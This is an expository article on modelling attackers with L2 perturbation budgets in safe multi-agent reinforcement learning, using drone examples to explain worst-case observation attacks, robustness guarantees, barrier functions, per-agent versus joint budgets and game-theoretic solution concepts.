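# Modelling an attacker with an L2 perturbation budget in safe multi-agent control

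## Safe multi-agent control and the attacker who perturbs the state

Safe multi-agent control is the design of rules that let several agents, such as warehouse robots, delivery drones or self-driving cars at a junction, reach their goals without colliding or entering some other dangerous condition. Many researchers now obtain these rules by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which simulated agents try out actions and gradually learn to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. A controller that keeps its agents apart in simulation may still fail when its information about the world is wrong. Sensors drift, satellite positioning degrades between tall buildings, and someone may falsify the data. A common test for this weakness assumes an attacker who can change the controller's information by a limited amount and always picks the most harmful change.

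### Agents, policies and two meanings of safety

In a system of four delivery drones whose routes cross, each drone is an agent whose state lists its position and velocity. The joint state s = (s₁, …, s_N) collects the states of all N agents, and no drone observes all of it. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), agent i has a local observation oᵢ that holds the states of its neighbours, so the observation changes length as other agents enter and leave its neighbourhood.

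A policy πᵢ is the rule that maps what agent i observes to its action. The action can be simple. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) models drone traffic in which each aircraft follows a fixed route and only chooses whether to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate, in increments of 2.57 metres per second. Such policies are decentralised, meaning that each drone runs its own and no central computer coordinates them. This helps them scale to many agents. Qin and colleagues trained a controller with eight agents and then ran it with up to 1,024, at low collision rates.

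The joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) and the current state s determine the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states. The agents receive a reward R(s, a), such as for progress towards their destinations. The goal of training is to find policies that maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This model is called a Markov game, or a Markov decision process if there is only one agent.

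There are two ways to model safety. In the strict version, the designer specifies a set of dangerous states that the policy must never let the system enter. Qin and colleagues define this set by distance, counting two agents as colliding when they are less than a threshold κ apart. If κ is 2 metres, coming within 1.9 metres even once is a violation, regardless of the rest of the flight.

The looser form puts a limit on an average. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a safety cost Cⁱ(s, a), which is never negative, and call for policies that satisfy

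E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cⁱ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ cⁱ

for every agent i, where cⁱ is a threshold that the designer sets. If a collision costs 1 and the threshold is 0.1, then (leaving discounting aside) one collision in ten flights is acceptable.

Setting the threshold to zero in theory turns the average form into the strict one, but it makes training unstable, as Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. The popular training methods multiply violations by a weight that rises when the cost exceeds the threshold and falls when the cost is below it. A non-negative cost can never be below zero, so the weight never falls. Both forms therefore remain in use, and the attacker's task differs between them. One well-timed deception is enough against the strict form. Against the average form, the attacker has to raise the mean cost past the threshold,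 and a policy that normally stays well below it can absorb some increase.

### The attacker as a function

The attacker is a function ν that replaces the true state s by a false one, ν(s), subject to

‖ν(s) − s‖₂ ≤ ε.

The double bars with the subscript 2 denote Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The false states that satisfy the inequality form a ball around s, called the L2 ball, whose radius ε is the perturbation budget. The attacker is given a budget because nothing could be guaranteed if the attacker could show the drones any state at all.

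*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the order of events for a single agent in a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the system is in state s, and the attacker computes ν(s). The agent chooses its action as if ν(s) were the true state, and the system then moves on from s. ν is assumed to depend only on the current state and not to change over time. The worst case is the outcome under the ν in the allowed set that gives the agent the lowest expected reward.

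A fixed policy and a fixed attacker therefore combine into a new policy, which acts in s as the original policy would act in ν(s). The attacker can only induce actions that the original policy would take somewhere else in the ball, so it cannot push a drone sideways directly. It has little influence if the policy acts in nearly the same way throughout the ball, but a great deal if the policy switches abruptly from "hold" to "accelerate".

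*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a small path-planning problem in which an agent has to get past a round obstacle to reach a goal. The shortest safe path is a curve that just touches the obstacle's edge. But if the agent observes the obstacle slightly to one side of its true position, a straight line to the goal appears to clear it. The agent takes that line, which is optimal for the scene it observed, and hits the real obstacle.

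Suppose two drones collide when they come within 2 metres of each other, and drone A always passes its neighbours at 2.5 metres. Drone B hovers beside A's route. An attacker with a budget of 1 metre moves B's reported position 1 metre further from the route. Drone A straightens its path to pass 2.5 metres from the reported position, which brings it within 1.5 metres of the real B, and they collide.

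He and colleagues also illustrate a remedy. The attacker can shift the observed position by at most ε, so the true position lies within ε of the observed one. The agent can therefore draw a circle of radius ε around the observed position and plan a path that avoids the whole circle. Drone A would stay 3 metres from the reported position instead of 2.5, which makes its flight longer even when nobody attacks. In their two-agent version, the obstacle is another agent moving towards a goal, and the circle moves with it. The path must then account for where the other agent is at each moment, and each agent's mistakes also affect the other.

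### Physical disturbances and random noise

An observation perturbation changes only what the agents observe, while a physical disturbance, such as a gust of wind, changes the drone's motion. The traffic model of Zongo and colleagues can represent both. Wind is a velocity added to each aircraft's own in the equation of motion, and corruption of the satellite positioning signal enters the rule that generates the agents' observations. The model computes the reward from the true state, because collisions happen in the real airspace even when the observations are wrong.

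Disturbed dynamics and false observations require different mathematical models. Robust Markov decision processes, an older model, let an opponent choose the worst transition probabilities from a given set while the agent still observes the true state. Zhang and colleagues consider that model better suited to changed physical parameters, such as a heavier load. A controller with a guarantee against one kind of harm is not necessarily protected against the other. For example, a controller that holds its course in strong wind may still steer into a neighbour whose reported position is wrong.

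*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) distinguishes the raw observation from the state information that an agent receives, and lets its attacker change only the raw observation. For a drone that navigates by camera, a budget on the raw observation limits changes to pixel values but does not directly limit any distance in metres.

Engineers usually model noisy sensors with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues and He and colleagues both point out that these probabilities cannot represent an attacker who looks for the worst error. In the example of drone A, an error that moves B's reported position towards the route only produces a wider detour, while an error in the opposite direction produces the collision. Random errors occur in both directions and partly cancel over time,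 but the attacker chooses the dangerous direction every time.

In an intermediate case, Zongo and colleagues replace the accurate observation with the most harmful allowed one with probability R, so the timing of the corruption is random but its content is not. They bound each entry of the observed state separately, so the allowed perturbations form a box rather than a ball. The box lies inside the L2 ball whose radius is the Euclidean norm of the vector of bounds, and it contains the L2 ball whose radius is the smallest bound.

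### Where the model came from

The idea of an attacker with a perturbation budget comes from image classification. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a photograph that it would otherwise label correctly. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, produces them in one step. It computes how the network's error varies with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. The method therefore limits the L∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change in any single coordinate, to ε. In 2017, Huang and colleagues used attacks of the same type against policies that play Atari games from screen images.

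Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to short lists of physical quantities, such as the positions and velocities of a simulated robot, and limited the L2 norm of the noise. They defined a successful attack as one that pushes the agent towards its worst action, the one with the lowest estimated future reward in the current state. A classifier's wrong labels have no such ranking. Their simplest attack draws several small random shifts, checks which action each would cause, and keeps the shift that leads to the lowest estimate. This degraded the trained policies, and a second attack, which follows the gradient towards the worst action, degraded them further. They then trained policies against these attacks but tested them under changed physical parameters, such as mass and friction, so the paper offers little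 evidence on how well such training protects against false observations.

Zhang and colleagues then supplied the theory for one agent with their 2020 model, and He and colleagues extended it to many agents. Safety constraints were added last, and Zhu and colleagues describe their 2026 study as the first of attacks on safe multi-agent reinforcement learning. This is one reason much of the evidence has to come from related settings.

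### What a threat model must fix

A threat model fully specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Two experiments with the same ε may involve very different attackers, so a reader comparing them should look for seven things.

- *The goal.* The attacker may want to lower the reward or to raise the safety cost, and Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that attacks designed for the first purpose do not always achieve the second.

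- *The knowledge.* A white-box attacker knows the inner workings of the policies. Zhu and colleagues grant theirs the global state and the victims' algorithms; *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* grants access to the network's weights, which lets the attacker compute the most damaging direction. A black-box attacker lacks this access, and may have to build its attack on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. White-box tests are the natural choice for a safety audit, since a guarantee against the better-informed attacker also covers the other at the same budget.

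- *The number of compromised agents, m.* He and colleagues assign an attacker to every agent. Zhu and colleagues let the attacker alter the observations of only m agents and pick those m at random, so that a lucky choice of victims does not inflate the result. That is fair as a measurement, but it is milder than the true worst case, in which the attacker would also choose the victims.

- *The norm.* Most work on false observations uses L∞, according to Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*. An L∞ attacker may move every coordinate by ε at once, so with d coordinates the shift can have a Euclidean length of √d · ε. Protection against the L∞ attacker therefore implies protection against an L2 attacker with the same ε, but a successful L∞ attack may lie well outside the L2 ball.

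- *The radius and its units.* Pattanaik and colleagues scale every state variable to between 0 and 1, so their ε is a fraction of each variable's range. Without a sensible scale, a single radius mixes metres with radians. Chen and colleagues added a constant 0.4 to one variable at a time for a simulated hopping robot, a shift of the same length in L2 as in L∞. The average reward, 3,548 without noise, barely changed when they shifted the angle of the torso (3,584) and collapsed to 415 when they shifted its angular velocity.

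- *A per-agent or a joint budget.* With a per-agent budget, each compromised agent's observation has its own ball of radius ε, and He and colleagues also allow a different radius εᵢ for each agent. With a joint budget, one ball covers all the perturbations together. The gap grows with the team: four agents with a full ε each add up to a joint shift of length 2ε. Neither version by itself captures a shared source of error. When a drone broadcasts a falsified position, as in the setting of Zongo and colleagues, all its neighbours receive the same false position.

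- *A limit per step or per episode.* *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses L∞, renews the attacker's budget at every time step, as do Zhu and colleagues. Other attackers may act only at some steps, and have to choose their moments. A per-step limit keeps each false observation close to the truth at that instant, but it does not keep the drone close to its intended course. An attacker who shifts the reported position by the same half metre at every step can cause a small steering error each time, and over a hundred steps those errors can carry the drone much further than half a metre.

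## Why guarantees need a limit on the attacker, and what an L2 limit means

An attacker without a budget can give the agents the same observation in every state, such as a picture of empty airspace. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it takes the same action at every step. A policy with memory can vary its actions, but only in a fixed sequence, because its observation history is the same wherever the drones are. Any guarantee must then hold for that sequence from every possible starting state. Drones that cross at a junction normally have no such guarantee, unlike drones that stay parked on the ground.

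Zhang and colleagues work through a small case with three states and two actions. The right action earns 1 point per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so a policy that always chooses correctly collects 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. Action 2 is right in the first state, and action 1 is right in the other two. The attacker may present any state as any other. It shows the second state when the system is in the first, and the first state when the system is in the second or third. The policy that collected 100 points now chooses wrongly every time and collects nothing. A policy that tosses a coin in every state collects 50, with or without the attacker, because it ignores the observation.

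The example fits their remark that the problem can become trivial if the attacker may change the state arbitrarily. Chen and colleagues constrain the attacker for a similar reason, to make the problem well-posed.

### One action for every state in the ball

With a budget, the observation o still gives the agent some information, since the true state must lie in the ball of radius ε around o. The agent does not know which point in this ball is the true state, because the attacker can produce o from any of them.

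A deterministic memoryless policy assigns one action to the observation o. If that action is unsafe in any reachable state in the ball, the attacker can wait for that state and then show o. The policy is therefore safe only if the action is safe in every reachable state in the ball. Here, a safe action avoids a collision now and leads to a state from which the policy can keep avoiding collisions.

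To guarantee safety, an agent needs a single action that is safe in every state consistent with its observation, not just a safe action for each state. Suppose a drone 0.6 metres wide flies towards a doorway 1 metre wide and is too close to brake. It clears the frame if its centre passes within 0.2 metres of the doorway's centre. If the attacker's budget lets it shift the doorway's observed position by up to 0.1 metres, the drone can aim at the observed centre and get through. With a budget of 0.3 metres, the true centre may lie 0.3 metres to the left or right of the observed one, and no single course clears the frame in both cases. A drone with room to brake would be safe at either budget, because stopping is safe wherever the doorway is.

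Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, put this requirement into a formula. They use a control barrier function h, which is non-negative in the safe set and whose rate of change ḣ the controller must keep from falling too low. For a measurement y, let X(y) be the set of states that could have produced it. Safety follows if, for every measurement,

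max over u, min over x in X(y), of [ ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ] ≥ 0,

where u is the control command and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. (The paper writes supremum and infimum for maximum and minimum.) The order matters: the controller commits to u first, and the condition then takes the least favourable x. The term α(h(x)) lets h decrease while the system is well inside the safe set, but not once it reaches the edge.

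This condition is hard to check directly, so Dean and colleagues replace it with one that the controller can compute at its estimate of the state. If the estimate's Euclidean error is at most ε, the ordinary barrier condition must hold at the estimate with an extra margin of

ε · (L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖₂).

The Lipschitz constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how much the parts of the barrier condition can change per unit of change in the state. The margin vanishes as ε goes to zero. It grows with the size of the command, so a violent evasive manoeuvre needs more margin than a gentle one.

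The guarantee needs two qualifications when the error comes from an attacker. Dean and colleagues consider imperfect perception, with an error that varies continuously with the state, while an attacker may jump abruptly from one false state to another. The guarantee also lapses whenever no command satisfies the condition and the controller breaks it at a high penalty, using a slack variable that Dean and colleagues note engineers often add.

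Later work keeps the same requirement. The controller in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) acts on an estimate of the state, but the barrier condition must hold at the unknown true state. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives two thresholds for the uncertainty. Up to the first, a controller that satisfies a strengthened barrier condition keeps the system in the original safe set. Between the first and the second, the guarantee covers only an enlarged set, so the system may leave the original safe set by a limited amount.

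*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) takes a trained policy and looks for the largest ε at which no sequence of perturbations, each within the budget, leads to an unsafe state. It defines unsafe states by the environment's true state rather than the agent's observation, because a pixel image has no property that corresponds to a collision. If the policy already crashes without an attacker, this ε is zero. The exact value is usually too hard to compute, so the paper computes a provable lower bound.

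Under the average form of safety, an action may be unsafe in part of the L2 ball as long as the expected safety cost under attack stays below the threshold. This guarantee still requires a limit on the attacker's perturbations, because without one the attacker can raise the safety cost of any policy that relies on its observations.

### Guarantees without a limit on magnitude

Some researchers do prove safety against falsifications of any size. *Certified Resilient Collision-free Control Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-agent Systems* (Wang, Rajabinezhad and colleagues, 2025) studies follower agents that must stay within the region spanned by a group of leaders. Each follower runs an observer, which estimates where the follower should be relative to the leaders. The attacker adds false signals to the observers and to the control commands. These signals may grow forever, as long as their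 norms stay below exp(κt) at time t for some constant κ that the defender does not need to know.

To prevent collisions, a safety filter replaces the corrupted command with the nearest command that keeps every pair of followers at least a distance d apart. Wang and colleagues simulated four followers and four leaders with d = 0.3, and started the attack after 3 seconds. The followers' deviation from the leaders' region diverged under a standard controller but settled down under the new one, where the followers also kept their distance from each other.

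The filter uses the followers' true positions, and the attacker does not alter its output. The collision guarantee therefore holds even when the commands and the estimates of the destination are corrupted. If the attacker could falsify the positions without limit, the filter would keep each follower 0.3 away from its neighbour's false position instead of its true one. The proof that the followers stay near the leaders is weaker, because it treats the filter's correction as bounded whenever the set of admissible commands is bounded. The corrupted command must also be bounded.

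In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) let the attacker falsify measurements by any amount, but only on a fixed set of at most s of the p sensors. The attacker knows the true state, the equations of motion and the defence. The defender knows the linear equations of motion and keeps a record of past measurements and commands.

The defender can identify the true state with certainty exactly when the system is 2s-sparse observable, meaning that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2s are removed. The 2s comes from comparing two explanations of the same data. Under each explanation, at most s of the p sensors are attacked, so at least p − 2s are unattacked under both. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

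When this condition fails, several states remain plausible, and Tan and colleagues require one command that satisfies the barrier condition for all of them. The argument is the same as for the ball, with a list of plausible states in its place. They test this approach on a simulated vehicle in the plane with eight sensors, two for each coordinate of position and velocity. The attacker controls three sensors and invents a starting state that obeys the vehicle's equations of motion. Four starting states fit the data, and the defender cannot tell which is real. The controller still keeps both the real trajectory and the invented one inside the safe region.

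The simulation also shows that even a large falsification can be hard to detect. A false history that obeys the laws of motion looks like a real one, however far it is from the truth. Detecting it depends on the sensors the attacker does not control. If the attacker controls all p sensors, every state is plausible and the defender again cannot tell which one is true.

Limiting the number of attacked sensors can require a lot of computation, because the defender examines every possible set of unattacked sensors. There are 56 such sets when three of eight sensors are attacked, and about 40 billion when 15 of 40 are. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not scale to large systems for this reason. Some certificates for communicating agents also limit the number of bad messages rather than their size.

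These results still require a limit on the attacker, but they show that it can be a limit on the number of corrupted sensors instead of a distance. A distance limit suits cases where all the sensors are slightly wrong, while a limit on the number suits cases where a few sensors are wrong by any amount.

### The worst shift in an L2 ball

Let V be the quantity that the attacker wants to lower, such as the expected future reward, as a function of the shifted state s + δ. For a small shift, V changes approximately linearly:

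V(s + δ) ≈ V(s) + ∇V · δ.

The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each coordinate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product ∇V · δ cannot be lower than −‖∇V‖₂‖δ‖₂, and the budget limits ‖δ‖₂ to ε. The attacker reaches this lowest value by moving directly against the gradient with its whole budget:

δ* = −ε ∇V / ‖∇V‖₂, with a loss of ε‖∇V‖₂.

An L∞ attacker can shift each coordinate independently by up to ε. It therefore shifts every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction lowers V. This lowers V by ε‖∇V‖₁, where ‖∇V‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

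If the gradient of V is (3, 4) and ε = 1, the L2 attacker chooses δ = (−0.6, −0.8) and lowers V by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The L∞ attacker chooses δ = (−1, −1) and lowers V by 7. Its shift has an L2 length of about 1.41, compared with 1 for the L2 attacker, so part of the extra decrease comes from the larger shift.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives the general rule for image classifiers. If the attacker can change the input by at most ε in the p-norm, the largest first-order increase in loss is ε times the q-norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The gradient is therefore measured in the L2 norm for an L2 budget and in the L1 norm for an L∞ budget. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) concludes that the type of attack determines which norm should be used to measure vulnerability.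 A designer who expects an L2 attacker should keep the L2 norm of the gradient small.

When the attacker changes only the observation, the drone is still in state s, but V(s + δ) is the value of being in the shifted state. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that minimising V(s + δ) is the wrong objective. The attacker should instead minimise Q(s, π(s + δ)), the expected future reward of being in s and taking the action the policy chooses when it observes s + δ. They found a similar mistake in the attack by Pattanaik and colleagues, which evaluated the action at the shifted state, and report that the corrected attack was more successful.

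The derivation above still holds if we replace V with this Q and take the gradient with respect to δ. By the chain rule, that gradient combines how strongly the action responds to the observation with how strongly the reward responds to the action. Suppose a drone changes its speed by 2 metres per second for each metre of error in a neighbour's reported position, and each metre per second of wrong speed reduces the reward by 5 points. A metre of error then reduces the reward by 10 points, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 metres can reduce it by 1 point. Halving the drone's response to the observation would halve this loss.

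All of this is an approximation for small ε. If the gradient itself changes by at most L per unit of distance, the true loss is at most

ε‖∇V‖₂ + ½Lε²,

so the second term matters more as the budget grows. At a point where V is at its maximum, the gradient is zero and only the second term remains. Policies that choose between a few separate actions are harder still, because a tiny shift usually changes nothing and then, at some boundary, switches the action completely. The gradient contains no information about how far away that boundary is.

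### Converting between L2 and L∞

With d coordinates, the L∞ ball of radius ε contains the L2 ball of radius ε and lies inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d. In the example with gradient (3, 4), an attacker causes a loss of 5 when confined to the smaller L2 ball, 7 when confined to the L∞ ball, and about 7.07 when confined to the larger L2 ball.

A guarantee carries over to any smaller set of perturbations, and a successful attack carries over to any larger one:

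| Known result at radius ε | What follows |
|---|---|
| Guarantee in L∞ | Guarantee in L2 at radius ε |
| Guarantee in L2 | Guarantee in L∞ at radius ε/√d |
| Successful attack in L∞ | Successful attack in L2 at radius ε√d |
| Successful attack in L2 | Successful attack in L∞ at radius ε |

The factor √d makes some of these conversions nearly useless for long lists of measurements. Zhang and colleagues use the same L∞ budget, ε = 0.075, for a simulated hopping robot with 11 state entries and a simulated humanoid with 376. The largest shift this allows has a Euclidean length of about 0.25 for the hopper and 1.45 for the humanoid, which is almost six times as long.

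Guarantees weaken in the same way. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) converts an L1 certificate to an L2 one, which involves the same factor, for small colour images with 3,072 values each. An L1 certificate of radius 4 becomes an L2 certificate of radius about 0.072. The paper studies L2 robustness at a radius of 0.141, about twice as large, with a method designed for the L2 norm.

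Even the conversion that keeps the radius may force a designer to accept a more conservative policy than necessary. In two dimensions the L2 ball fills 79 per cent of the L∞ ball of the same radius, but in ten dimensions it fills only a quarter of one per cent. A designer who proves safety for the whole L∞ ball to cover an L2 attacker is therefore mostly guarding against shifts that this attacker cannot make.

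The difference in damage between an L2 and an L∞ attacker with the same budget depends on the gradient of V. If V depends on only one coordinate, the two attackers do equal damage. If V is equally sensitive to all d coordinates, the L∞ attacker does √d times as much.

Wu and colleagues use both the L2 and L∞ norms. Given an L2 budget for changes to the raw camera image, they compute an interval for each coordinate of the state that the network predicts from the image. Together the intervals form a box, so the L2 ball of images becomes an L∞ ball of predicted states.

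### Per-agent and joint budgets

In a team with m compromised agents, the damage also depends on whether the budget is per agent or joint. Under a joint budget, the squares of the individual shifts can total at most ε².

Let gᵢ be the part of the gradient that belongs to the observation of agent i. The first-order losses are

per-agent: ε(‖g₁‖₂ + … + ‖g_m‖₂)

joint: ε√(‖g₁‖₂² + … + ‖g_m‖₂²).

For two agents whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, with ε = 1, the loss is 7 under a per-agent budget and 5 under a joint one. These match the earlier example because a per-agent budget works like L∞ across the agents and like L2 within each agent. If all m agents are equally sensitive, the loss grows in proportion to m under a per-agent budget and √m under a joint one.

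The conversions have the same form as before, with √m in place of √d. A guarantee for per-agent budgets of ε also covers a joint budget of ε, but a guarantee for a joint budget of ε covers per-agent budgets of only ε/√m. A joint budget prevents the attacker from fully deceiving all the drones at once, but it doesn't protect any individual drone better than a per-agent budget does, because the attacker can still use its whole budget on one drone.

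Per-agent budgets suit drones with separate sensors, since an error in one receiver does not limit the error in another. A joint budget suits an attacker that must divide a limited resource, such as transmitter power, among the agents, provided the budget matches how the shift it can cause depends on that resource.

### Two drones and a gap

The budgets can be read as distances in a hypothetical example where two drones must stay at least 1 metre apart and a tracking system reports their positions. The attacker can shift the reported positions by δ₁ and δ₂, so the true separation may be smaller than the reported one by up to ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖₂.

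With a per-agent budget of ε = 0.1 metres, the attacker does the most harm by making each drone appear 0.1 metres further from the other than it is. The reported separation is then 0.2 metres too large, so the controller must keep it at 1.2 metres or more. With a joint budget of 0.1 metres, the attacker does the most harm by splitting the budget equally. Each report then moves by 0.1/√2, or about 0.07 metres, so the controller must keep the reported separation at about 1.14 metres or more. If the attacker could only shift both reports by the same amount in the same direction, the reported separation would stay correct and 1 metre would be enough.

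Now let several drones fly abreast through a gap. Treat each drone as a point, and suppose that the outermost reported positions may be 4 metres apart, with the clearance from the walls already subtracted. With per-agent budgets, neighbours need a reported spacing of 1 + 2ε metres, so n drones fit if

(n − 1)(1 + 2ε) ≤ 4.

Five drones fit at ε = 0, four at 0.1, three at 0.5, and only one above 1.5. With a joint budget the spacing is 1 + √2·ε, because the attacker can spend everything on whichever pair it likes. The largest budgets that each formation tolerates are, in metres:

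| Drones abreast | Per-agent ε | Joint ε |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| 1 | any | any |

As the attacker's budget grows, the number of drones that can be guaranteed safe falls in steps. Five drones fit only with no room to spare, so any positive budget removes the fifth. Raising the per-agent budget from 0.05 to 0.15 metres removes no more drones, but raising it to 0.20 metres removes another.

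Accounting for the walls can make the number of drones that fit fall faster as the budget grows. If the 4 metres limit the true positions of the outermost drones instead of the reported ones, each of these drones must also keep ε away from its end of the gap, so the usable width falls to 4 − 2ε. Four drones still fit at a per-agent budget of 0.1 metres, but only two fit at 0.5 metres, and above 0.75 metres the drones have to go through one at a time. Wind that pushes the drones themselves would require additional spacing.

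## Game theory: the attacker as an opponent and the limits on its harm

The spacing of the drones in the gap depends on a single exchange in which the controller commits to a distance and the attacker then picks the worst shift. During a flight, this exchange repeats at every step, and each outcome changes the starting state for the next. Game theory models this repeated exchange by treating the attacker as a player with its own policy and objective.

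### A game without a best policy

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) defines a state-adversarial Markov game in which n agents share one reward. Each agent has its own adversary, which knows the true state and shows the agent a state from an allowed set. This set always contains the true state and can be an L2 ball around it. As in the single-agent model, the system evolves from the true state. The adversaries try to minimize the team's expected total reward.

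Because each agent has a separate adversary, the agents can receive contradictory observations. Two drones that should land on different pads may each observe that pad 1 is nearer, and both head for it. Single-agent theories do not cover this case because they have only one observation per step.

Once the agents' policies are fixed, a worst adversary always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. The adversary then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which its actions are the false states and its reward is the negative of the agents' reward. Such a process always has an optimal policy, which does the most harm from every starting state.

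Han and colleagues call the agents' joint policy totally optimal if its worst-case value is at least as high as that of any other policy in every state, and they prove with a counterexample that some games have no such policy. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall with one opening, on the left or on the right, and earns 1 point for getting through and 0 for hitting the wall. Wherever the opening is, the attacker can show the drone either layout. If the drone always flies left, its worst-case value is 1 when the opening is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. Always flying right reverses these values, and choosing by coin toss earns 0.5 on average in both cases. No policy has a worst-case value of 1 in both cases, so none is best in every state.

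A Nash equilibrium, the usual alternative, is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. Han and colleagues require this to hold in every state, and prove that such an equilibrium need not exist either. The wall example has no such equilibrium. When the opening is on the left, the drone could earn 1 by always flying left, so in equilibrium it must already earn 1 there. The attacker must also be unable to lower that value, so the drone must fly left whatever it observes. By the same argument, an opening on the right requires the drone to fly right whatever it observes, and no policy can meet both requirements.

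The requirement that the equilibrium hold in every state cannot be met here. If only the average reward matters and the opening is on the left in 70 per cent of flights, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker always shows "left" and the drone always flies left. The drone earns 0.7 on average, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

Han and colleagues therefore propose an objective that averages over the starting state s₀:

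max over π of E[ min over χ of V(s₀; π, χ) ],

where π is the agents' joint policy, χ is the adversaries' joint policy and V is the expected discounted reward. They call a maximising π a robust agent policy and prove that one exists in every game with finitely many states and actions. The agents commit first and the adversaries respond, which suits a fleet whose software stays fixed after deployment. Positions in real airspace vary continuously, so the existence proof covers a drone only after someone has divided its positions into a finite grid.

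A robust agent policy can exist and still be unsafe. In the wall example, always flying left is a robust agent policy, but it hits the wall in 30 per cent of flights. Suppose instead that the drone can stop and score 0, and that a crash scores −10. Flying left then scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 on average, so the robust agent policy is to stop. The worst-case objective protects safety only if the designer includes safety in the reward or imposes it as a separate constraint.

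### Why an equilibrium exists in a related game

He et al. prove that an equilibrium does exist under certain conditions in a very similar game. Each agent has its own reward and its own adversary, which receives the negative of that reward. The adversary chooses an action b, and the model's perturbation function f turns the true state s into the false state f(s, b). In a robust equilibrium, no agent or adversary can gain by changing only its own policy.

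According to Han and colleagues, this existence result depends on the adversaries' policies being bijective mappings. A bijection maps each true state to a different false state, leaving none out, so it relabels the states without losing information. If an adversary always swaps "left" and "right", a drone that knows this can swap them back and get through the wall every time. Han and colleagues prove that their own game becomes an ordinary Markov game when the adversary follows one fixed bijection. Under any other fixed policy, the game becomes a partially observable problem, the kind engineers use to model noisy sensors.

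It also matters that the attacker is fixed, because a drone that has committed to trusting its observations still hits the wall if the attacker then switches from showing the true layout to showing a swapped one.

The bijection condition prevents an attacker with an L2 budget from mapping two true states to one observation, which is a natural attack. In the doorway example, the attacker with the larger budget can report the same centre for a doorway further left and for one further right. An equilibrium under the bijection condition therefore offers little reassurance to a designer who needs one action that is safe throughout the ball. Han and colleagues go further and argue that a Nash equilibrium is a poor goal here, since adversaries can corrupt it.

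### Attackers who want violations

In both games the adversaries reduce reward, but an attacker targeting safety may have a quite different goal, such as causing collisions. If false observations make every drone hover, the fleet earns no reward but is as safe as it can be, because no drone hits anything.

Liu and colleagues study a single agent under the average form of safety, with a threshold κ on its expected safety cost. They call an attack effective if it raises the safety cost, and stealthy if it does not lower the reward. Stealth matters because an operator who monitors deliveries per hour would notice a sudden drop. They then define two attackers with the same budget:

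- The maximum-cost attacker chooses the false observations that make the safety cost as high as possible.
- The maximum-reward attacker chooses those that make the task reward as high as possible.

The argument that the second causes violations, even though it seems to help the agent, starts from what Liu and colleagues call tempting policies. These earn more reward than the best policy that respects the constraint. Every tempting policy must violate the constraint, because no policy that respects it can earn more than the best one that does. Suppose the best safe delivery policy earns 100 points. If false observations make the drone earn 103, its behaviour under attack amounts to a policy that earns 103, which must be unsafe. The drone might earn the extra points by cutting corners near other aircraft.

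This proof holds only if the budget is large enough for the attacker to push the reward above the optimum and the policy under attack is optimal. A trained policy usually isn't. If the optimal reward is 100 points and an attack raises a trained policy's reward from 90 to 95, the reward is still below the optimum, so the proof doesn't show whether the attack makes the policy unsafe. The proof also doesn't establish the size of the violation, which could be a tiny excess over κ.

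An optimal safe policy has so little protection against the maximum-cost attacker because, when tempting policies exist, it uses up the whole safety allowance, so its expected cost equals κ. To prove this, Liu and colleagues allow the agent to pick one of two policies at random at the start of an episode. Suppose κ = 0.1, a safe policy has cost 0.06 and reward 100, and a tempting policy has cost 0.26 and reward 110. An agent that picks the tempting policy with probability 0.2 has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.1 and an expected reward of 102. This mixture satisfies the constraint and earns more than the safe policy alone, so the safe policy was not optimal. The same improvement is possible whenever a policy's expected cost is below κ.

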